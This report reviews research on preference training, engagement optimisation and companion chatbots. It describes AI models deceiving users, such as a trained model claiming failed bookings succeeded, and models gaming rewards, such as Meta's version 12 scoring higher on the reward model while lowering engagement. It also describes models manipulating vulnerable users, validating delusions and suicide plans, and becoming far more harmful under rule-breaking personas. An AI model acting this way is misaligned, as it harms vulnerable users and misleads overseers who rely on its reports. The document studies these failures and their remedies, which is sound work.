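Role-play and warmth training give a model examples to copy. In preference training the model writes its own replies, and each one receives a reward, which is a single number. A model trained only to raise that number can drift into strange behaviour, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise: average reward − *β* × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

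KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's replies. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models move apart. The number *β* sets how heavily the penalty counts. If training could give the model any probabilities at all, the best solution would be:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / *β*) ÷ *Z*

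*Z* rescales the results so they add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it, with 1/*β* in place of *β*, to explain why preference training can make models more sycophantic.

Suppose a user writes that they have stopped taking their psychiatric medication and feel wonderful. The model can either congratulate the user or ask what happened and suggest calling the doctor who prescribed it. The congratulatory reply gets 2 more units of reward, and *β* is 1.

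| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward / *β*) | Starting probability × weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The probability of the validating reply rises from 10% to nearly 50%. It would reach 86% with a weaker penalty (*β* = 0.5), but only 23% with a stronger one (*β* = 2).

Many reward schemes could produce the 2-unit lead. Under the usual method of learning rewards from comparisons, a lead of 2 means people pick the validating reply about 88% of the time. A developer could instead give 2 points for a thumbs-up, a point for each star in a rating, or a tenth of a point for each extra minute of conversation. The validating reply's new probability would be 0.45 whether it earned a thumbs-up, two more stars or 20 more minutes. The calculation is also the same for a virtual girlfriend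 and a research assistant, although their users may reward different replies.

Shapira and colleagues show that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost never gives the validating reply. If the starting probability is one in a thousand, the same reward raises it only to about seven in a thousand. Earlier safety training therefore offers some protection, but less if the developer repeats the process, using each new model as the next starting point. Each round multiplies the odds of the validating reply by 7.4, so after four rounds a reply that started at one in a thousand would appear about 75% of the time.

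### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would learn harmful behaviour from approval alone. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one kind, a user treated the chatbot as a therapist and described a temptation, such as returning to drugs. In another, the user wanted to book something, but the booking tool failed with an error only the chatbot could see. The other two kinds concerned politics and whether to try something harmful for the first time. Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all of the situations.

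Llama also wrote the simulated users' messages and rated the replies. In the conversations about trying something harmful, the researchers found its ratings unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead. In each round of training, the current model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this with the updated model until satisfaction stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't need two replies to the same message.

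When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users to act on the temptations they described. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users tended to give it bad ratings when it admitted the error.

Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for endorsing a relapse, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mix of users in the therapy setting. Some users had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour almost exclusively with them.

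This fits the formula, which applies separately to each conversation. The user's background is part of the model's input, so training can raise the probability of a validating reply for one kind of user and leave it low for everyone else. The targeting still appeared when the descriptions of exploitable users didn't call them gullible.

The researchers tried two main remedies:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into every round, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.
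- **Filtering.** GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best throughout. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model's scores didn't differ from the original model's. A company that checked only average scores could therefore miss that its chatbot treats those users badly.

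This is an early result from small models, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice on harmful actions unrealistic, and they ran no trial with real people, partly because it could be unethical. Their experiment shows that a model can find and exploit users who reward dangerous advice, if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many people would give such advice a thumbs-up.

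Shapira and colleagues later found that reward models often give a higher reward for agreeing with a false belief than for correcting it, and that optimising for those rewards changed behaviour in every configuration they tested. Companies have also published results from training on real users' reactions, but none measured the effect on vulnerable people separately.

### Rewarding characters for conversation

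By 2023, Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, was rewarding continued conversation. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Drawing on a collection of 50 million partial conversations, they trained a small reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted reward.

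The reward only selected replies and didn't retrain the chatbot, but Shapira and colleagues show that selection has an effect similar to retraining. If one reply in ten is validating and the reward model always prefers validating replies, choosing the highest-scoring of four replies raises the validating share to 34%.

Conversations became up to 70% longer. In a 30-day test on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three rewards with no reward at all.

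| What the reward model predicted | Increase in conversation length | Increase in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

Of the three rewards, the one that prolonged conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. Even on an app designed for entertainment, time spent is evidently not the same as willingness to return.

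Irvine and colleagues measured engagement, not harm. Chai later had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial companion apps in the 2025 study, so its record doesn't suggest that rewarding conversation inevitably produces clinginess. However, Chai's training may have changed by then.

Meta has trained its characters for engagement more thoroughly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared replies by how engaging they were. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the chatbot, with the same kind of penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model was a running average that included newer versions, so it also changed during training.

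Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much those users engaged. The exception was version 12, which had learned to score well on the reward model without pleasing people. Its replies scored higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta then capped this rate of higher-scoring replies at 65% for later versions.

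Meta noticed that mistake because engagement fell. If a version had raised engagement by making lonely users dependent, it would have looked like a success by the same measure. Meta did run separate safety checks, including automatic filters on messages and adversarial testing before each release. But the main response measures that Nie and colleagues list cover things like emoji, preachiness and unnecessary refusals, and none covers dependence or crises. A reply urging a user to see friends more often could plausibly count as preachy.

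### Hearts, thumbs-ups and GPT-4o

Users' approval has also shaped general assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's general assistant partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, but a reward model learned to predict which ones would. The researchers added this model's score to two existing rewards, for helpfulness and safety, both learned from paid annotators' judgements.

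The version trained with the most weight on heart reactions received 28% more of them in live use. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so a general assistant trained on approval improved most, in its users' judgment, at the tasks companion products are built for. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal.

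However, this reward taught the assistant to end conversations rather than prolong them, because people often attach a heart as they finish one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the number of follow-up questions fell by about half. In one example, the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart offered an unhappy user sources of help. Rewarding hearts and rewarding longer conversations can change a model's behavior in opposite ways, even though the arithmetic may be the same for both.

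OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, and users quickly complained of absurd flattery. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, one user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI started restoring an earlier version on 28 April. It first explained, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

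OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including one to memory, had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) attributed the problem more directly to training on approval in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They reported that the teams that examined the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

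The withdrawn update was live for only about four days, so it can't explain much of the harm linked to GPT-4o. Adam Raine, for instance, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered the restored version too sycophantic as well.

OpenAI's use of user approval to train GPT-4o extended beyond the April episode. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the model learned from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization". Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because the model was popular. This is better evidence of a lasting cause than the April episode, although it comes from people involved in the training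 and not from an experiment that removed the signal.

### Engagement targets at OpenAI and Character.AI

A company can favor engagement when it chooses which model to release, even if the training doesn't reward it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company tested several candidates for that month's update on some of its users. People preferred one candidate's replies and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said this model felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway, and later admitted it was wrong to put the positive user results ahead of its testers' doubts.

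OpenAI had seen this problem before with Replika, a companion app that its technology powered in 2020. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide. OpenAI and Replika's maker later stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

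GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" over competition that December. According to the Journal, Altman's memo referred to user signals like those that had shaped GPT-4o.

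OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That must be true of many of them, but return rates can't be used to tell satisfied users from dependent ones. In the British trial, some participants wanted the model more while liking it less, and a company counting visits could easily mistake them for satisfied customers.

The lawsuits contain accusations but little evidence about training. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims in the eight states' October complaints against OpenAI resemble those that Meta settled in August over its social media products. Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. No comparable record of internal decisions has emerged from Character.AI, and the settlement of Garcia's case removed one chance of getting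 it at trial. Without such a record, we can't assume that Character.AI trained its models as Chai or Meta did.

### The case that helpfulness training protects

Several of the assistants with the most helpfulness training do well in a crisis, which suggests that this training is not the main danger. In MIRROR-Eval, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did far less harm to suicidal users than Replika or the Character.AI personas. A base model has no particular tendency to recommend a crisis line, so much of this behaviour in the best assistants must come from later training or from the controls around them.

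The people who judge replies can reward a referral or a refusal as easily as flattery. OpenAI says it rewards answers for being correct, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users. It says its existing main reward had limited sycophancy until the April update added new signals that weakened that reward's influence. Han and colleagues' results are consistent with this account, because giving more weight to hearts lowered the score from a helpfulness model trained on annotators' judgements.

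Developers can also train and test against flattery directly. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI added one to its release process after the April episode. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests used on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, measures how often a model tries to manipulate people and whether it changes what they believe and do. These measurements could catch behaviour that the older sycophancy tests missed in Williams and colleagues' models, provided the participants include the kind of people a model might target.

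Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreement to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. In the medication example, subtracting 2 units from the validating reply's reward returns its probability to 0.1. The correction is hard to apply because developers need to know when the user is wrong. They can look up the answer to a factual question, but they can't look up whether a despairing user has misjudged their own life.

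This is a strong case against blaming helpfulness training as a whole, but a weaker case against blaming training on users' approval for the risk in both kinds of product. Grok is a general assistant, and it did as badly as Replika in the same suicide test. The good results also come from companies that noticed how training on approval was affecting their models and corrected for it. A small companion company that used the same reward without that correction would have no reason to expect equally safe results.

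### Approval now or judgement later

"Helpfulness training" can mean two things. In the stricter sense, an annotator follows guidelines to judge whether a reply would help the user. In the looser sense, the user's own reaction counts as proof of help. Han and colleagues reserve the word "helpfulness" for annotators' judgements, which seems the better usage. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal fits the looser sense, while Chai never claimed that its reward measured help.

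| Product | Sold as | Who judged the replies | What earned a higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai, 2023 | Persona product | Users, by their behaviour | Continued conversation, without a request for another reply |
| Meta's characters, 2024–25 | Persona product | Trained annotators | Being more engaging |
| Meta's assistant, 2025 | General assistant | Users and annotators | Hearts, helpfulness and safety |
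| ChatGPT, April 2025 | General assistant | Users, alongside other sources | Thumbs-up ratings, added to the existing rewards |

Trained annotators don't necessarily make a considered judgement about whether a reply helps. Meta's annotators had time and instructions, but they were told to decide which reply was more engaging. Annotators who are asked about helpfulness can also prefer agreement, and Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to this kind of bias in human judgements. But the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can't tailor a manipulative reply to that person's weaknesses as it could to a user's.

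Vulnerable users are the most likely to judge an answer differently at first than they do later. Someone who asks for a recipe can soon tell whether it was good, but someone who has stopped taking medication may be grateful for a chatbot's congratulations that evening and regret them when the symptoms return, long after the thumbs-up has entered the training data. The *Times* investigation cites studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Not all of them would reward a chatbot for agreeing with a delusion, but the group is much larger than the 2% that was enough in the simulation.

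A longer delay would help only if the developer also asked the right question. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention and trust as signals next, but a dependent user might score highly on both. Asking users a month later whether a conversation had left them better off would come closer to capturing their considered judgement. However, the answers would be slow and expensive to collect, and the users harmed most might be the least likely to reply.

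## Does the character or the underlying model matter more?

Among ordinary companion characters, such as a friend or a therapist, the choice of character probably matters less than the model that plays it. But characters written to be cruel or criminal can undo much of a model's safety training. No study appears to have varied characters, models and product layers together, so this comparison relies on studies that changed one at a time.

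### Companion roles on ten models

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models playing companion characters in 1,300 settings. (MIRROR-Eval, whose first author is also called Liao, is by a different team.) For each setting, GPT-4o wrote a user's background, a companion suited to that user, and a situation likely to provoke one of 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, from manipulation to encouraging suicide. A Gemini model then played the user, with instructions to press for that behaviour, while the model under test was given only its character's description and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the behaviour had appeared, and its judgments closely matched those of human judges on a sample.

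The researchers ran separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The table gives the share that were unsafe.

| Model playing the companion | Average of all four lengths | One turn | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.80% | 1.24% | 5.39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.70% | 3.49% | 8.12% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 6.99% | 2.72% | 9.86% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.97% | 3.73% | 9.62% |
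| MiniMax-M3 | 11.54% | 2.63% | 18.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.20% | 9.00% | 32.21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.33% | 12.02% | 38.98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.48% | 16.93% | 49.84% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 40.63% | 23.18% | 51.06% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.18% | 23.02% | 57.91% |
| All ten | 20.68% | 9.80% | 28.14% |

The models all played the same characters, so the 39-point range must come largely from the models themselves. Knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict its safety, since GPT-4o mini failed nearly ten times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna and OpenAI made both. Short tests can also be misleading, as MiniMax-M3 was the second safest model after one turn but the fifth safest after seven.

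*CompanionSafe* has no condition without a character, so it can't show how much playing a companion adds to the risk. The gap between models also depends on how hard the simulated user pushes. The researchers repeated part of the test on three of the models with different simulated users. When Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, as in the main test, GPT-4o mini's failure rate was 43 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's. When GPT-4o mini played the user, the difference was less than 12 points. Real users vary at least as much in how hard they push, and most are not trying to make their companion misbehave.

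Infidelity, one of the 13 harms, is also debatable. A companion counts as unfaithful if it expresses love for someone other than the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 27% of the conversations designed to provoke it. Each harm had the same number of settings, so infidelity accounts for more than half of that model's failures. Infidelity can hurt a user, but a possessive character like Ani could get a perfect score on this harm, and exclusive devotion may be worse for an isolated person.

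### Different characters on one model

MIRROR-Eval instead compared different characters on the same model. Its best friend, therapist and bully cheerleader all ran on PipQueak 2, Character.AI's default. The share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours varied only from 85.0% to 92.5% across these characters. They differed much more in the kind of harm they did. The table uses MIRROR-Eval's detailed counts to show the average number of times each behaviour occurred per conversation.

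| Behaviour | Bully cheerleader | Best friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming a user who had no plan | 4.60 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Validating harmful beliefs of a user who had no plan | 1.35 | 1.93 | 3.62 |
| Validating harmful beliefs of a user with a plan | 2.17 | 4.28 | 2.32 |
| Glorifying suicide, advancing a plan or giving methods to a user with a plan | 3.70 | 6.23 | 4.06 |

The best friend was the most dangerous of the three characters once the user had a plan, so a parent who steered a child from the bully to the friend could have made things worse. In two published excerpts, the friend narrated the user's preparations as scenes in a story. A model trained for role-play might well continue whatever story the user gives it.

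Wei and colleagues tested far more characters, but with very different questions. They chose 200 characters on each of 16 character platforms, half of them popular and half picked at random, and put 5,000 questions to each group of 100. The questions came from an existing safety benchmark and covered subjects such as crime, fraud and toxic content. On average, 65.1% of the platforms' answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general models. Joyland had the highest rate, at about 80%, and LoveScape had the lowest, at just under 39%. Character.AI, the platform with the most notorious court cases, had the third lowest.

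The gap between 65.1% and 17.7% doesn't measure the effect of the characters alone, because the general models, which answered without a character, also differed from the platforms in their training and product layers. The comparison between characters is more useful here, since the researchers subtracted each platform's average from its characters' scores.

| Type of character | Unsafe answers, compared with the platform's average |
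|---|---|
| Villains, criminals and sex workers | More than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About 13 points higher |
| The user's enemy | 8 points higher |
| The user's lover | 7 points higher |
| The user's friend | 4 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About 10 points lower |

Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, though the difference was statistically significant on only eight. Platforms therefore have a commercial reason to tolerate unsafe characters. These are correlations, and people who write cruel characters may also give them other instructions that make them unsafe.

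The study is weaker evidence about vulnerable users. Each question began a new chat, so the failures that build up over several turns in *CompanionSafe* had little chance to appear. The researchers also left out Replika because it isn't a character platform. Their most relevant result is that general models almost never gave unsafe answers to questions about misconceptions, while the typical character platform did so about 60% of the time.

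### Why the two ranges can't be ranked

The 39-point range across models and the 7.5-point range across characters measure different things, so the wider range doesn't necessarily mean that the model matters more. *CompanionSafe* tests whether one particular harm appeared in a conversation of up to seven turns, while MIRROR-Eval tests whether at least five harmful behaviours appeared in 20 turns. The Character.AI characters' failure rates were also close to the ceiling. The best character failed 85% of the time, so the worst character's failure rate could be at most 15 points higher, however much more harm it did. Ten models will also usually span a wider range than three characters because there are more of them.

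Wei and colleagues' results avoid some of these problems because both comparisons use the same scale. The best and worst platforms were about 41 points apart, while cruel characters were about 23 points worse than humble ones. This also suggests that the character matters less. But the difference between platforms reflects the product layer and the kinds of character each platform attracts, as well as the model.

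The character seems to matter more in studies that also test the model without one. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), attempts to get harmful replies from the small model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 3.3% of the time with no persona and 17.3% of the time when the system prompt described one. The rate was 5.9% when example dialogues conveyed the persona instead, so how a developer writes a character can matter as well as who the character is.

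The effect is far larger when someone writes the character to break a model's rules. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three general models harmful questions, first plainly and then after telling the model to play someone likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist. The rate of harmful replies rose from 0.5–4.5% to 65.3–88.5%. The character mattered much more here than the choice of model. Training can also produce large differences, as it did between Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger.

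The answer depends on which characters a product allows. A company with one gentle companion has more to gain from choosing a safer model, while a platform that lets anyone write a villain has to worry about both the model and the characters. Refusal tests may not help much in choosing a model. Qwen3-32B, the worst companion in *CompanionSafe*, was the third safest of the ten general models that Wei and colleagues tested without a character. The two tests differ too much for the character to explain the whole reversal with confidence, but a start-up that relied only on the question-and-answer test could have made a bad choice.

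### A teddy bear on a general model

AI toys are an everyday example of a character added to a general model. In 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer advocacy group, tested four toys sold for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o, according to Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*. The National (2025) reports that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in depth in conversations of more than ten minutes. PIRG wrote, in a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), that two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, much as companion apps do.

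A character can raise the risk without changing the model's reply, by attracting users for whom the reply is unsuitable. Kumma's instructions for lighting a match would be fine for an adult with a camping stove, but they were dangerous because its user was supposed to be a small child.

The bear's character didn't make these failures inevitable. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy made changes after a safety audit, and when PIRG tested Kumma again the following month, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. FoloToy may have improved the controls, switched to another model or both, so we can't tell from this episode whether the controls or the model made the difference.

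Other toys still have similar problems. PIRG tested seven in 2026, and two, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as the conversations continued. PIRG doesn't appear to have sent the same messages to the underlying models without the toys' characters, which would have shown how much the characters contributed.

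A filter built for companions may do better than a general one. *CompanionSafe* trained a guard model, CompanionGuard, to judge whether the latest reply in a conversation is safe. The model learned from benchmark conversations that ended at the first harmful reply, each paired with a copy that ended one reply earlier. It classified 73.5% of new examples correctly, compared with 59.6% for the best existing guard model given the same definitions. Two other widely used guard models did not correctly identify any cases of manipulation or control, so a company that relies on an ordinary filter could miss some of the harms most typical of companions.

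CompanionGuard still raised a false alarm on 27% of safe examples. The safe examples were unusually hard to classify because many came from just before a conversation went wrong. The team measured only detection, so it is unclear how much harm the guard would prevent if a company put it between a companion and its users.

### When an assistant drifts out of character

A general assistant doesn't always stay an assistant, even when nobody gives it another role. Lu and colleagues found a way to measure this inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer questions as itself and in 275 other roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and recorded its *activations*, the internal lists of numbers that steering vectors alter. They then calculated a direction:

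assistant axis = average activations as itself − average activations in other roles

A reply's position along this direction shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual assistant character. The researchers gave the three models no system prompt and had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

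The drift depended mainly on what the user had just said. Emotional disclosures were among the messages that caused it, and practical questions brought a model back. This may help explain why, over long conversations, assigned characters became more like the ordinary model in *Persistent Personas*, while the assistants in this study became less like it.

Drift makes harmful replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. In one conversation, a simulated user who had told nobody about a trauma withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised to be with them forever and didn't encourage them to talk to anyone else. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. Euryale, the role-play model from the simulated crises, is a version of the same Llama, so this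 conversation is slight evidence that role-play training doesn't explain all of Euryale's failures.

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy, *activation capping*, which stops the model from drifting too far:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 3. If the position falls to 1, the formula adds 2*v* and brings it back to 3. If the position is 5, nothing changes.

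Capping reduced harmful replies to the rule-breaking characters by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the two conversations with capping, Qwen encouraged the user to connect with other people and Llama recognised signs of serious distress. In another replay, Qwen still played a crooked information broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A companion might therefore keep some of its character while behaving more safely, though nobody has shown this for a romantic partner. None of the three models was a frontier model, and real users may cause more or less drift than simulated ones.

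### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would combine every character with every model and every product layer, and send the same simulated users to each combination. One version could use these conditions:

| What varies | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Character | None, kind friend, possessive partner, cruel villain |
| Model | Four models, from the safest to the least safe in *CompanionSafe* |
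| Product layer | None, crisis filter and age check, features that encourage longer use |

This gives 48 combinations. With MIRROR-Eval's six users, two stages of crisis and ten conversations for each, the test would need 5,760 conversations, six times as many as MIRROR-Eval.

Testing the combinations matters because a character's effect may depend on the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these shares of conversations were harmful:

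| | No character | Possessive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Safer model | 5% | 10% |
| Less safe model | 30% | 85% |

The partner character adds 5 points to one model and 55 to the other, so the size of its effect depends on the model. A difference like this is plausible, since role-play training weakened refusals much more in some small models than in others.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) has the closest existing design. It tested three models, each with a default, a sarcastic and a cold persona, and replayed the same user messages to every combination in 100-turn conversations on four subjects, including mental health. But it measured whether the model's style stayed stable, and it didn't vary the product layer. Replaying fixed messages makes the comparison fair, but a scripted user can't become calmer or more desperate in response to a reply. A test of crisis handling should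 therefore use both scripted users and users who react, including some who only hint at what is wrong. It should also report how often each serious behaviour occurs, which would avoid the ceiling in MIRROR-Eval.

In *Persona Non Grata*, five example dialogues with no personality slightly lowered the rate of harmful replies, from 3.3% to 2.8%. A fair comparison would therefore give the model a neutral prompt in the same format as the character's, so that only the character differed.

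Outside researchers could run part of this experiment now. Wei and colleagues note that some character platforms let users choose the underlying model, so researchers could change the model while keeping the character and platform the same. To test characters that a company has trained into its model, they would need the company's help or would have to train the same character into several open models. To measure harmful attachment, they would have to randomly assign volunteers to combinations of character and model and follow them for months, with safeguards for anyone who became distressed.

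## Which changes have reduced the failures, and where does the law draw the line?

Both retraining a model and rewriting its system prompt have reduced failures in tests, though most of the figures come from the companies that made the changes. There is much less evidence about age limits and parental controls. California's law on companion chatbots probably covers a general assistant that someone uses as a partner, but it is easier to argue that New York's does not.

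### What OpenAI's retraining achieved

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the 700 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that August, each group contains about a million people, with some in both. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change a good deal as its methods improve.

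The company measured the update's effect in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Fall in failures in live traffic | Fall in failures found by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The live-traffic figures and automated scores compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. A failure is any reply that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's own written standard, so a 65% drop in failures doesn't mean that harm fell by the same amount.

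The measured improvement depends heavily on who judges the replies. On emotional reliance, failures in the automated test fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, but clinicians found only 42% fewer bad replies. Different baselines may explain some of the gap. Clinicians aren't a perfect standard either, since they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

The live-traffic figures are the hardest to interpret because OpenAI changed the product at about the same time. In late September it began testing a system that switched emotional messages to a more careful model, according to Nick Turley (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI links the fall in self-harm failures to additional safeguards as well as the improved model.

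The clinicians compared replies from different models, so routing is unlikely to explain their results. They are decent evidence that retraining helped. But OpenAI didn't publish separate results for each training change, so we can't tell whether, for example, giving less weight to users' thumbs-ups caused the improvement.

OpenAI has since built its rules for under-18s into training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of a test of those rules, including emotional reliance and self-harm. Astra also did better on a kind of test that general assistants had often failed, in which no single message in a conversation reveals the danger. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on deliberately difficult cases.

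Changes outside the model are part of the remedy for scattered warning signs. ChatGPT can now combine safety signals from separate conversations, which helps if someone mentions losing a job on Monday and asks a worrying question on Thursday. In OpenAI's tests of summaries designed for this purpose, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them, so the protection seems to do little harm to everyday replies.

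### The same model with and without its system prompt

Anthropic's tests isolate the effect of the system prompt better than OpenAI's live-traffic figures do. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how several models handled long conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the system prompt from Claude's website and without any system prompt. Another Claude model played the users. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

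| Model | No system prompt | Website's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 100% |

The prompt raised every model's score by 21 to 42 percentage points. Without it, the best and worst models were only 11 points apart, so here the prompt mattered more than the choice between recent Claude models. The margins of error are wide, at up to 14 points either way, but not wide enough to explain the pattern.

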